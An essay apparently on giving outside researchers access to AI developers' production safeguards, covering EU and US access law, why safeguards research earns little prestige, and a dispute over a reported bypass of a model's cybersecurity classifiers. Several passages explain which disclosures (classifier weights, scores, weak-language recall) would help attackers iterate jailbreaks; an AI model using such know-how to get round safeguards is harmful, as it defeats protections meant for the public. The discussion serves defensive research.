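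Security risks vary with the kind of access. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026), a report for the British think tank RUSI supported by Google, lists seven risks, including theft of the model, ways around its safeguards, accidental exposure, stolen credentials, and access that continues after the work has ended. The Tamil study avoids most of these because the researcher receives no weights, scores or working attacks, but stolen credentials and lingering access remain possible. For these, Charnock and colleagues recommend ordinary remedies such as accounts that expire automatically and records of what each user did.

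Developers also worry that disclosure will help attackers, but the risk depends on what is disclosed. Security engineers generally expect a good system to hold up when people know its design, and Anthropic has published the architecture of its two-stage system and the formula that combines the scores. Details of the running system are more dangerous. Someone with the classifier's weights could try millions of rewordings on their own computer without risking an account. An attacker who knew only the threshold would gain little, but one who also had the scores could see whether each rewording came closer to success. The most dangerous disclosure is a jailbreak that still works, which researchers should withhold until the developer has had time to fix it.

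Publishing error rates requires similar care. An attacker who learns that a classifier has low recall in Tamil knows which language to use, but he gains almost nothing from learning that it wrongly blocks many harmless Tamil requests. Researchers could publish wrongful-block rates at once and delay recall figures until after a repair. Even a block rate can help an attacker, because very few blocks in a language may mean that the classifier can't process it. But a developer may also call a number dangerous when it is only embarrassing, so someone independent should judge requests to withhold results.

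Trade secrets are a stronger reason to restrict access to the model than to withhold a table of errors. Charnock and colleagues point out that attackers can use output probabilities to work out details of a model's architecture. A wrongful-block rate doesn't reveal those details. Competitors could use the number of exchanges in each language to estimate the developer's market, but the developer could publish the rates and their intervals and keep the totals private.

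Legal liability is harder to dismiss. Strauss and colleagues observe that detailed logs can reveal bias or leaks of private data, and a plaintiff could cite the Tamil result in a discrimination claim. They think companies will need a liability safe harbor before they take part. The safe harbor should cover sharing the data but not the conduct the data reveals. Otherwise a company could escape responsibility for a harmful practice by letting researchers study it.

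Access also takes staff time. Engineers have to extract the records, someone has to review the code, and reviewers have to read the exchanges. Charnock and colleagues suggest that companies appoint one person to coordinate evaluations and use standard terms, so that they don't negotiate each project from scratch. They also warn that privacy-preserving tools remain slow for large computations, and that enclaves still required everyone to be online at once. The first study would probably take far more staff time than the 250 hours of reading. Paying for that time is a modest expense for OpenAI or Google, but it could be a serious one for a small developer.

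### What the law requires

A good design doesn't help researchers if developers can refuse to adopt it. Beers and Toner want legislation as a backstop. They cite the proposed US Platform Accountability and Transparency Act, which would require social media companies to share data with researchers whose projects the National Science Foundation had vetted. The table lists the main measures relevant to AI developers as of December 2026. SB 813 and AB 1405 appear as they stood when California legislators debated them in 2025.

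| Measure | Who gets access | To what | Do independent academics qualify? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | Outside evaluators | Models and information about their safeguards | Only if the developer selects them |
| EU AI Act, Article 92 | The European Commission and experts it appoints | Models under investigation | Only if the Commission appoints them |
| EU Digital Services Act, Article 40 | Vetted researchers | Data from very large platforms and search engines | Yes |
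| California SB 53 | State officials; the public | Incident reports; published safety documents | No special access |
| California SB 813 (bill) | Private bodies approved by the state | What they need to certify a developer | Only through such a body |
| California AB 1405 (bill) | No one; it would register AI auditors | – | They could register, without a right of access |
| New York RAISE Act | State officials; the public | Incident reports; published safety documents | No special access |
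| White House accord (voluntary) | Outside assessors | Safety controls | Only if the developer selects them |

The American state laws mainly require companies to publish documents and report incidents. SB 53 makes large frontier developers disclose how far outside evaluators took part in their assessments of catastrophic risk, but it doesn't give evaluators a right to take part. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, takes a similar approach. Illinois's SB 315 raises the same question of whether outside researchers get access. A law can require a company to publish documents and give an auditor access without requiring it to let a university run its own code on the logs.

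The White House accord is voluntary, and the developers choose who assesses them, as OpenAI did for its embedded assessments.

The EU's code of practice, which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, goes further for the most capable models. It calls for "appropriate" access for outside evaluators without defining the word, and treats 20 business days as enough for most evaluations. Charnock and colleagues read it as requiring at least their AL1, including information on how well the safety filters perform, but they acknowledge that others may disagree. The code is about severe risks such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. It might support a study of how many attacks a classifier misses, but a study of Tamil speakers being wrongly blocked would be outside its main focus.

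The Digital Services Act offers academics much more. Under Article 40, a national regulator can require a very large platform or search engine to give researchers data for studying systemic risks in the EU, or whether the company's measures against those risks work. Applicants must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, show that they can protect the data, and publish their results free of charge. The Act also requires very large platforms to undergo independent audits, in which the auditors can examine source code and relevant data. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) cites these audits as evidence that outside scrutiny is feasible.

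ChatGPT has to meet the law's strictest requirements by January 2027, according to Slaughter and May, and Article 40 is one of them. How much of ChatGPT the article covers may be disputed, because the law was written for platforms and search engines and people use ChatGPT for much else. The article probably wouldn't cover requests that businesses send through the API. It probably also wouldn't cover chatbots with too few EU users to count as very large, unless they are part of a larger service that does count, as Grok is part of X.

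The Tamil study would fit Article 40 well, since the systemic risks in the law include harm to freedom of expression and to equal treatment. OpenAI could ask the regulator to change the request if complying would expose trade secrets or weaken the service's security, but it would have to propose another way to provide the data. It could plausibly argue for withholding scores and thresholds, but it would have much more trouble explaining why it could not count wrongful blocks in two languages.

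## Why does this work seem to earn less prestige than work on models?

Even if developers opened their records, researchers might not want to study them, because they may expect work on filters and bans to do less for their reputations than work on models. That expectation combines three claims. There is fairly good evidence that few papers on production safeguards get published, weak evidence that other researchers cite those papers less, and only indirect evidence that they respect the work less.

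### Counting the papers

Strauss and colleagues report that only four of 1,178 papers on the safety and reliability of generative AI address moderation and filtering. They collected 9,439 papers on generative AI from January 2020 to March 2025, each with an author at one of five companies (Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI) or six US universities (Carnegie Mellon, MIT, New York University, Stanford, Berkeley and Washington). They then used a keyword search and a check by a language model to select the 1,178 on safety and reliability.

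None of the four is about a chatbot's safeguards. Two describe how Google moderates advertisements, one is about open-source software projects, and one is about moderating toxic content. The count is almost certainly too low, because it omits Meta's Llama Guard (2023) and Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (January 2025), which both came from companies on the list during those years.

In the paper, Strauss and colleagues don't explain how they picked out the four. None of their eight research categories is for production safeguards, so a paper on a jailbreak filter could have gone under alignment, testing, or privacy and security. They also left out system cards, where developers publish many of their results on safeguards. In 2026 they published a peer-reviewed version in *IEEE Access* with the same totals and cut-off date.

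The AI Disclosures Project's *We analyzed over 9,000 Generative AI Papers…* (2025), the team's summary of its paper, says that 96% of companies' safety output addresses only concerns that arise before deployment. But in the paper, the other 4% is a share of all the companies' generative-AI papers, not just those on safety. As a share of safety papers, it would be roughly 12% if companies and universities had the same proportion of safety papers in each subject. Neither figure measures work on safeguards, because the search terms behind them covered subjects such as medicine, finance and copyright.

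A newer count gives safeguards a larger share. In *Whose Safety?*, Silva (2026) examined 69,290 papers that ten conferences on machine learning, language processing and AI ethics accepted between 2020 and 2025. The study is mainly about how seldom safety research deals with racism, but it also shows what safety researchers work on. Silva used language models to identify 2,182 safety papers from their titles and abstracts, 1,282 of them from 2025. The table shows some of the topics. Interpretability is the study of what happens inside a model, and scalable oversight is the study of how to supervise models on tasks that people can't easily check.

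| Main topic | Papers | Share of safety papers |
|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | 761 | 34.9% |
| Red-teaming | 422 | 19.3% |
| Alignment training | 398 | 18.2% |
| Safeguards | 124 | 5.7% |
| Scalable oversight | 113 | 5.2% |
| Monitoring | 18 | 0.8% |
| Scheming and deception | 14 | 0.6% |
| Dangerous-capability evaluations | 11 | 0.5% |

Interpretability has about six papers for every one on safeguards. However, safeguards have far more papers than scheming or dangerous-capability evaluations, two subjects behind much of the public concern about AI. A small number of conference papers is therefore weak evidence that a subject lacks prestige.

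These counts also miss some work. Silva left out preprints, workshops, journals and company reports, and Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, note that the latest safety research often appears as preprints and blog posts. Each paper is counted under only one main topic, so an attack on a deployed filter probably counts as red-teaming. Some research on safeguards is framed and published as ethics rather than safety, such as the papers Silva found showing that toxicity and hate-speech classifiers harm speakers of African American English. Those papers are relevant to safeguards because a classifier that wrongly flags one dialect more than another has a false-positive problem.

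The shortage is much clearer for research on deployed systems. Only about 17 of the safety papers (0.8%) used evidence from them, so more than 100 of the 124 safeguards papers did not.

### Do other researchers cite it less?

Strauss and colleagues found that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each had far more citations for safety research than any of the six universities. This lead came mainly from papers on alignment and on testing and evaluation, while research on ethics and bias made up a larger share of the universities' citations. Strauss and colleagues did not report citation counts for the four moderation papers.

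A topic can have few total citations because it has few papers, so the total can't show whether researchers neglect those papers. Strauss and colleagues give both citation totals and paper counts for eight areas of risk in deployed AI, including misinformation, persuasion and medical use. Across these areas combined, university papers averaged about 23 citations each and company papers 75, compared with 22 and 78 for all generative-AI papers. Papers on these areas were rare, but researchers cited them about as often as generative-AI papers overall.

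This is only weak evidence about safeguards, because the eight areas cover different work and a few popular papers can dominate an average. Finance supplied about a third of the citations in both groups, and only 18% of the finance papers were about safety. The data also omit OpenAI's main paper on training models with human feedback, which had 13,000 citations and would have raised the company's total by 73%.

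An author's employer seems to matter more than whether the paper is about deployment. After allowing for topic, Strauss and colleagues estimated that a company paper had about a 9% chance of being among the most-cited 1%, compared with 2% or less for a university paper. An outside researcher would still have that disadvantage if she switched from safeguards to alignment. A fair test of the second claim would compare papers from the same year, conference and kind of institution.

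### Staff and money

Many people do work on safeguards. The Shallow Review of Technical AI Safety's *Safeguards (inference-time auxiliaries)* (2025), part of an annual survey of the field, estimates that the equivalent of more than 100 people work on them full-time. The survey's estimate for "iterative alignment", which adjusts a model's behaviour by training on its outputs, is over 500. Both numbers are rough, because Arb Research, which produces the survey, spent about two hours on each entry and used only public information. The larger number also includes the teams at most developers that carry out the later stages of training, and much of their work is ordinary product development.

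A field with a hundred full-time staff is substantial, but outsiders can see little of its work. The safeguards entry lists five papers, and two Anthropic researchers, Mrinank Sharma and Ethan Perez, co-wrote three of them.

AI companies' support for outside researchers has leaned towards work on models. The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that grades AI companies on safety, compiled a list of these support programmes in 2025. The largest sum on the list is the $10 million that OpenAI offered in 2023 for work on controlling superhuman AI systems. The topics OpenAI named were interpretability, scalable oversight and weak-to-strong generalisation, in which a weaker model supervises the training of a stronger one.

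OpenAI and Anthropic also gave safety researchers free API credit, usually up to about $1,000. That would pay for roughly a sixth of the 192,000-query experiment described earlier. The companies' standard usage policies applied to the credit, so it was of little use for measuring recall. The list doesn't cover foundations and governments, which may have different priorities.

### Do researchers respect it less?

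None of these studies surveyed researchers about whose work they admire. The claim that researchers respect safeguards research less than work on models is an inference from what they publish and what companies fund, and some of the evidence is against it.

*Constitutional Classifiers*, a paper about filters, has 43 authors, including Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, and Jan Leike, who had earlier co-led OpenAI's team on aligning superhuman AI. Both had their choice of projects and were willing to put their names on this one. Red-teaming, which includes attempts to get past safeguards, has more than three times as many conference papers as safeguards do, so breaking these systems is clearly a respectable subject.

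Officials are also interested in this work. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025), written to inform policymakers, highlights developers' use of several layers of safeguards, including monitoring after release. A NIST report (2026) on monitoring deployed AI, based on three workshops and a literature review, records repeated calls for guidance on methods. But a young academic's career depends much more on hiring committees and reviewers than on standards agencies.

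### Six explanations and what each predicts

If safeguards research does earn less credit, there are several plausible reasons, and each implies something that researchers could check.

| Possible reason | What should then be true |
|---|---|
| Nobody outside can reproduce results that depend on private data | Safeguards research on open models earns as much credit as other research on open models |
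| The work looks like engineering | New methods earn credit, while careful measurements of existing systems do not |
| Success is an absence of incidents | Attacks earn more credit than defences |
| Companies keep their findings internal | The subject has many staff and few papers |
| Researchers think the main danger lies in the model | A filter earns less credit than a trained refusal that stops the same attacks |
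| The subject falls between AI safety and AI ethics | Each field values only part of the work |

Private data are an obstacle because reviewers can't check a result that depends on a company's traffic, and other researchers can't build on it. However, researchers in AI ethics often want private data too, and Silva found that 4.8% of ethics papers used evidence from deployed systems, six times the share in safety. Some of those papers may concern systems that are easier to examine than a chatbot's safeguards, but the difference still suggests that habit is partly responsible. About 94% of safety papers relied on automated metrics, compared with 69% of ethics papers, so a safety researcher who reads flagged conversations one by one is doing something unusual for her field.

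The engineering explanation has some support. The annual survey labels its approach to safeguards "engineering", but it gives the same label to filtering training data, writing rules for a model's behaviour and monitoring a model's written reasoning. It also applies the label in part to a well-known interpretability method that breaks a model's activations into simpler pieces. The label therefore can't explain a difference in prestige between safeguards and subjects that share it. The data from Strauss and colleagues don't separate theoretical from applied research, as the AI Disclosures Project acknowledges, so they can't be used to test this explanation.

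A narrower version of this explanation is more convincing. Reviewers may reward a new technique more than a careful measurement of an old one. *Constitutional Classifiers++* would fit that pattern, because it describes a new kind of probe in detail but omits the system's precision on live traffic. This is only one example, though, and Anthropic may have had other reasons for the omission.

It is also easier to prove that an attack works than that a safeguard does. One transcript can establish that a jailbreak works, whereas a month without incidents may mean that the safeguard worked or that no serious attacker tried to get past it. The large number of red-teaming papers fits this explanation, but it fits the private-data explanation equally well. An outsider can demonstrate an attack through an ordinary account but can't measure how often the safeguard interrupts real customers.

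Corporate secrecy would explain how more than 100 full-time staff could produce so few visible papers. Strauss and colleagues found some decline in published AI research between 2023 and 2024, steepest at Google DeepMind, and cite a Financial Times report that the company was holding papers back for competitive reasons. Withholding papers would reduce published research on models too, but publishing on safeguards carries the extra risk of helping attackers. If secrecy is the main cause, the work may have high standing inside companies, where colleagues can see the results.

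Strauss and colleagues put more weight on ideas about risk, arguing that research on alignment and evaluation grew out of a philosophy of existential risk in which the model itself is the danger because it might act on its own. Arb Research's survey shows how that view can narrow a field. It defines AI safety as preventing "large unintended negative effects" from future systems and deliberately leaves out most work on misuse, although it includes safeguards. OpenAI's first embedded assessments also concentrate on alignment.

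But fear of catastrophe ought to raise the standing of some safeguards too, since developers built their strictest classifiers to prevent biological and cyber attacks. That fear also seems to have had little direct effect on what conferences publish. Silva found only 28 papers on biological risk, scheming, dangerous capabilities and AI control (methods for using a model safely even if it is working against its developers). Interest in how models work would explain the popularity of interpretability at least as well as fear of catastrophe does.

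Safeguards research also needs both communities that study AI's harms. Safety researchers care most about the attacks that a classifier misses, and ethics researchers about the people it wrongly blocks. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh used a language model to score how much 3,555 papers from the two fields engaged with the other field. It placed 95.4% of them in the group they call "disengagement". Reviewers in either field may therefore find a study that measures both kinds of error only half relevant. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh didn't examine safeguards papers separately, so this is a guess.

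### An analogy with data work

Machine learning has undervalued necessary work before. For *"Everyone wants to do the model work, not the data work"* (2021), Nithya Sambasivan and colleagues at Google interviewed 53 AI practitioners in India, East and West Africa and the United States who worked in high-stakes fields such as health and conservation. The interviews suggested that collecting and checking data earned less recognition than building models, although the models depended on it. Of the practitioners, 92% had experienced at least one "data cascade", in which an early data problem caused compounding trouble later.

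In both data work and safeguards research, failures can stay hidden for a long time and successes are hard to notice. But no outside company was keeping the data practitioners from their own projects' data, and their work still had low status. If safeguards research is similar, opening developers' logs to outside researchers would produce more papers without necessarily raising their prestige.

The analogy is limited because the interviews were about applied projects, not academic reputations, and 53 people can't represent a whole profession. A more hopeful precedent comes from NeurIPS, one of the main machine-learning conferences, which opened a separate track for papers on datasets and benchmarks in 2021. Researchers could then publish such work there without presenting it as a new model.

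### Separating access from prestige

Poor access to data and low prestige can each cause the other. Without data, researchers write fewer and weaker papers, so fewer students and senior academics take up the subject. With fewer people asking for data, companies have less reason to provide it. A count of papers would reveal little about which problem came first.

Researchers could test whether lack of access explains any difference in prestige by comparing papers that train an open model to refuse harmful requests with papers that put an open guard around the same kind of model. Neither kind of paper needs a company's data, so if the guard papers still earned fewer citations and lower review scores than refusal papers of similar quality, lack of access couldn't be the reason. Citation counts would miss papers that were never published, but the ICLR conference posts its reviews online, including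 those of many rejected submissions.

A developer could measure the effect of access with a lottery. If 40 qualified groups applied to study its classifiers and it had room for 20, it could choose at random and follow both sets for several years. The two sets would differ only by chance at the start, so any large difference in their publications and citations would probably be due to access. With only 40 groups, the lottery would miss small effects.

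Prestige itself needs a survey. Researchers could rate invented abstracts from one to seven for how much they would respect the work. The abstracts would report equally strong results and differ in two ways: whether the defence is a filter or a change to the model, and whether the data are public or private. Suppose that ratings have a standard deviation of 1.2 points and the smallest difference worth detecting is 0.3 points. For an 80% chance of detecting it, the number of researchers who should see each kind of defence is:

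*n* = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² / 0.3² ≈ 251

About 500 researchers, each rating one abstract, would be enough to learn whether researchers rate work on filters lower than work on changing the model. The same ratings would also show whether using private data lowers a paper's standing.

It would take about 2,000 ratings to learn whether making the data public narrows the gap between filters and models by 0.3 points, which is practical if each researcher rates several abstracts. If the gap disappeared when the data were public, wider access might be enough to raise the subject's standing. If it stayed the same, conferences and hiring committees would have to change what they reward.

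## Is this a good use of an outside researcher's time?

An outside researcher choosing a project has her reputation to consider, but also whether a developer would do the same work without her. If it would, she could spend the time on a problem that companies neglect.

### The case for leaving it to developers

The main argument against outside researchers working on production safeguards is that people should specialise where they have a comparative advantage, meaning the work where they are least handicapped compared with others. Outsiders are badly handicapped here because developers hold the logs and control the classifiers. Developers also have a commercial motive to do the work, since a filter that interrupts harmless requests annoys paying customers.

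Anthropic's handling of Claude Fable 5 supports this argument. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company doubled the number of researchers and engineers working on the model's cybersecurity safeguards in the month before launch. Understanding AI's *Anthropic’s Fable is the most locked-down public model we’ve ever seen* reports that when the model was asked "What is protein?" the day after launch, a filter passed the question to a weaker model. By the time the article appeared, the question got a normal answer. *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that in August, Anthropic cut the model's biology blocks by about 85% to reduce false positives, while still blocking work such as virology and toxicology.

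Delaney, Guest and Williams (2024), in *Mapping Technical Safety Research at AI Companies*, offer a way to find what companies neglect. They sorted 80 papers that Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI published between January 2022 and July 2024 into nine approaches to safety, and considered how much incentive companies had to pursue each approach. They single out three approaches that companies seemed likely to neglect:

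- model organisms of misalignment, which are models that researchers deliberately train to misbehave so that they can study them
- multi-agent safety, which deals with risks from AI systems interacting with each other
- safety by design, such as formal proofs that a system will behave in a certain way

Production safeguards are not on this list, so an outsider who wanted to fill gaps might well choose another topic. But companies publish little of their work on safeguards, so the number of papers is a poor measure of how much they do. The study also ends six months before Anthropic published its first paper on constitutional classifiers.

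The number of people already working on each subject matters too. Arb Research's annual survey estimated that the equivalent of more than 100 full-time people worked on safeguards and more than 500 on adjusting models through training. If each doubling of the staff on a subject adds the same amount of progress, one more person would add five times as much to a subject with 100 people as to an equally important one with 500. That advantage would disappear if the lack of data made an outsider only a fifth as productive on safeguards. The handicap varies widely between projects. An outsider can hardly tune a live threshold, but she can design a better test for a classifier about as well as an employee can.

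### Work that developers have less reason to do

A company has more reason to fix a failing safeguard than to tell anyone how badly it failed. Strauss and colleagues argue that companies may avoid studying or publicising problems that could hurt sales or attract regulation. They found that research on ethics and bias, including unjustified differences in how models treat people, now gets attention only from academics. They also complain that Anthropic documented fraud, malware development and political influence operations carried out with Claude without a matching investment in research on safeguards after deployment. Since that criticism in 2025, Anthropic has published *Constitutional Classifiers++* and enlarged its safeguards team.

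An outsider also can't tell from the size of the August cut in Fable 5's biology blocks whether Anthropic removed only mistaken ones. If it did, and customers kept asking the same kinds of questions, at most about 15% of the earlier blocks were correct. If some of the removed blocks had stopped dangerous requests, that share could have been higher, but the change would have made the model less safe.

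Commercial pressure is also weakest for small groups. Suppose one group of customers sends 0.1% of the harmless traffic and has ten times everyone else's rate of wrongful blocks. Lowering its rate to everyone else's would remove about 0.9% of all wrongful blocks, while cutting everyone else's rate by 10% would remove about 9.9%. A team trying to reduce complaints would sensibly work on the general improvement first, and might never get to the small group.

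Smaller deployers, such as a hospital or software company running an open-weight model on its own servers, have to supply their own safeguards and may have nobody who can build them. Strauss and colleagues note that the risks of these private installations remain largely unresearched outside companies. Frontier developers earn little from protecting these installations, although OpenAI, Meta and Google have released guard models that anyone can use.

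### Outside methods in a production system

Outside work has already contributed to at least one production safeguard. To compare Anthropic's classifiers, *Constitutional Classifiers++* set most of their thresholds on WildChat, a public chat log. Anthropic could have used a private sample of its own traffic, but then other researchers could not have tuned their classifiers to the same standard.

The system's linear probe also builds on public research. Cunningham and colleagues cite work on probes going back to 2016, and describe their training method as closely related to the probes of McKenzie and colleagues. Both methods give more weight to the tokens that look most harmful. Anthropic added smoothing of the scores. In its tests, the weighting and the smoothing each improved the probe, and the two together worked best.

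This shows that outside methods can reach production, but not how much difference they made. Anthropic had already researched classifiers that use a model's activations, and its researchers might have found the same design a few months later. Outsiders also attacked the system before it went into service. According to the paper's acknowledgments, the UK and US government institutes and FAR.AI, a nonprofit, red-teamed various versions.

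Some of the remaining problems suit outsiders well. The probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers it was compared with, and a university group could look for ways to reduce this on an open model. The group would not need customers' conversations for training, because Anthropic trained its classifiers on synthetic examples. It might not need an enormous dataset either, since Anthropic's probe stopped improving after about a quarter of the available examples. Researchers can also use open models to try two of the paper's suggestions: generating examples that teach a classifier where the line between harmful and harmless lies, and using the classifier's signals to guide the model as it chooses each word.

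### What the public could verify about the Fable 5 suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 alongside Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards that it offered only to selected partners. On 12 June, the US Commerce Department barred foreign nationals from using either model, after officials learned that researchers at Amazon, a major investor in Anthropic, had found a way around some of Fable 5's cybersecurity safeguards. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it shut off both models for everyone.

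*How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down* (Nolan, 2026) reports the administration's account, which White House adviser David Sacks posted on X. Sacks claimed that officials asked Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Amodei refused. Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* cites unnamed officials who said that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of Mythos 5. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the order rested on the government's evaluation of the risks and "wasn't based on a phone call" (S&P Global, 2026).

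Anthropic disputed both the danger and the refusal. Its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) says that the letter gave no details of the security concern and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. Anthropic had reviewed a report that it believed was the basis for the order, and considered the bypass narrow and the results minor. A source close to the company told Fox Business that Anthropic had never refused to fix anything. Anthropic also showed the report to Katie Moussouris, who runs a security company. She told Axios, in *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026), that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with the report's contents. She is an expert, but Anthropic chose her, and readers could not check her opinion against the report.

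The table sets out the main claims.

| Claim | Who held the evidence | What the public could check |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon's researchers got past a safeguard | Amazon, the government, Anthropic and Moussouris | Both sides agreed on this |
| The bypass opened up Fable 5's most dangerous abilities | Amazon, the government, Anthropic and Moussouris | Only conflicting descriptions |
| A China-linked group had already used the bypass | The government, according to unnamed sources | Nothing; Anthropic says officials never raised it |
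| Anthropic refused to fix the problem | People who took part in the calls | Only conflicting descriptions |
| Weaker models could do the same tasks | Anthropic | The names of the models, but not the full tests |
| A new classifier blocks the bypass over 99% of the time | Anthropic | Nothing; the company did not give the number of trials |
| The new classifier interrupts more harmless coding work | Anthropic | Customers could compare results if they had saved some from before |

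The most important disagreement is over how dangerous the bypass was. In Amazon's tests, Fable 5 identified several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, wrote code demonstrating how an attacker could exploit one. Anthropic reports that weaker models found the same vulnerabilities and that all eight models it tested could produce the same demonstration. If so, Amazon's results gave attackers little they could not get elsewhere. But success on easy tasks doesn't show whether the same bypass would have worked on harder ones. Finding out would have required trying harder tasks on Fable 5 itself, which ordinary researchers could not do while the model was offline.

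The government had some reason to worry. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #75* points out that Anthropic itself considered the model too risky to release publicly without its safeguards, so an easy way around them could be a security problem. The head of the UK AI Security Institute's red team reported "substantial progress" towards a universal jailbreak (SiliconANGLE, 2026), while Anthropic maintained that nobody had found one. Both statements can be true, but the public could not judge how close the institute had come.

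An independent technical assessment would have helped, and CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing centre, was the obvious body to publish one. When a member of Congress asked who had analysed the risk, Kessler pointed to CAISI. Anthropic reports that CAISI's researchers tested the old and new safeguards and found both "extraordinarily strong". Strong safeguards can still have one serious bypass, so this finding doesn't settle the dispute. According to the Center for AI Safety, officials had reportedly told CAISI earlier in June to stop publishing its evaluations. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* notes that the government did not publish the order either. Bloomberg did publish a copy.

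The Commerce Department withdrew the controls on 30 June, after Anthropic had trained the new classifier. Developers will repair a safeguard quickly under enough pressure, as the comparative-advantage argument predicts. But the repair also interrupted more harmless coding and debugging, and an outside researcher could have measured that increase without secret evidence. Suppose she had sent Fable 5 about 1,100 harmless coding prompts in the three days before the suspension, then sent the same prompts again under the new classifier. If the share of prompts blocked rose from 2% to 4%, she would have had an 80% chance of detecting the change.

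### A common scale for bypasses

The dispute also led Anthropic, with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, to propose a draft standard for rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. Anthropic asked academics and civil society for comments. Reviewers score how far a jailbreak takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of task it works on, how easily someone could turn it into an attack, and how easily attackers could discover it. They add up the scores to get a severity level, which they can raise but not lower.

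Developers can evidently work on common standards, though they published this one only after the government had forced a product offline. The scale also wouldn't have ended the argument over Fable 5. If a jailbreak gives attackers nothing beyond existing tools, scoring stops and the severity is 0. The Amazon bypass would score roughly 0 by Anthropic's account and much higher by the officials' account, so the two sides would still have needed to agree on what the model had done.

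Outsiders could test the scale by giving the same invented reports to several teams and checking how often the teams assign the same level. They could also develop a matching standard for wrongful blocks, which this scale does not measure. Developers have less reason to create one, because it would let customers compare developers' error rates.

### Comparing projects

The table compares five kinds of safeguards work with model-level alignment on open weights. The ratings are rough judgments, and individual projects will vary.

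| Project | Possible without private data? | Would the result transfer to deployed systems? | Would a developer do it unprompted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement methods | Mostly | The method would, but not the numbers | Probably for internal use, less often for publication |
| Wrongful-block audits | Yes, if blocks are visible | Directly, until the developer changes the system | For large groups of customers, less so for small ones |
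| Open guard models | Yes | Designs often would, error rates seldom | Several developers already do |
| Privacy-preserving analysis | The software, but not a study of live traffic | Directly | Unlikely if outsiders choose the question |
| Paid or embedded work | No | Directly | Yes, but largely on its own terms |
| Alignment on open weights | Yes | Methods often would, though larger models may differ | Yes, on a large scale |

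Measurement methods are probably the best choice for a researcher with no special access. A better way to estimate recall from a small sample, or a fair test of a severity scale, would be useful for many classifiers and stay useful when a company replaced its model. The main weakness of this work is that a company can use the method privately and never publish the result.

Wrongful-block audits are nearly as promising, and they have become easier since Anthropic published a list of what Fable 5's cybersecurity classifiers should and should not block. Debugging, secure coding and log analysis are supposed to be allowed, so a block there is probably a mistake. Anthropic deliberately blocks many "low-risk dual use" requests as a safety margin. An auditor can therefore report mistaken blocks separately from deliberate ones, whereas earlier researchers had to guess which were which. She needs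 only harmless prompts, so the risk to her account is much lower than in a test of recall. However, she would have to repeat the audit after each update, and it can't cover safeguards that operate silently.

Open guard models are worth building for organisations that run their own models. They are less useful for learning how a frontier developer's system performs, because guards with different policies and training make different errors. Large companies also release their own guards, so an outsider can contribute most where those guards perform poorly, such as in less common languages.

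Privacy-preserving analysis could let a researcher answer questions that no other outsider can, such as whether a classifier wrongly blocks one language group more than another. Anthropic's decision to keep Fable 5 customers' data for 30 days would provide enough records for a month-long study. But a researcher could spend a year on the software and the negotiations, and the company could still refuse. She should first get the company to agree to a particular study, or choose a tool that would also be useful elsewhere.

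Paid and embedded work gives access to the best evidence, and for a few people it will be the most valuable option. But there are few positions, and OpenAI's first agreements don't cover the classifiers that screen customers' requests. Before accepting, a researcher should find out whether she can publish an unfavourable result and say what the company refused to show her.

Alignment research on open-weight models has many advantages over all of these. Researchers can inspect and retrain the model, share everything they used, and protect people who run it without filters, at least until someone fine-tunes the protection away. But developers already do more of this kind of work than any other. OpenAI, for example, greatly improved its models' trained refusals between GPT-5.6 Sol and Astra. A researcher with a new idea about training should probably pursue it on open-weight models, especially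 if it concerns one of the neglected approaches that Delaney and colleagues identified. Someone whose main skill is statistics, survey design or a language that the classifiers handle badly is likely to contribute more by measuring safeguards.
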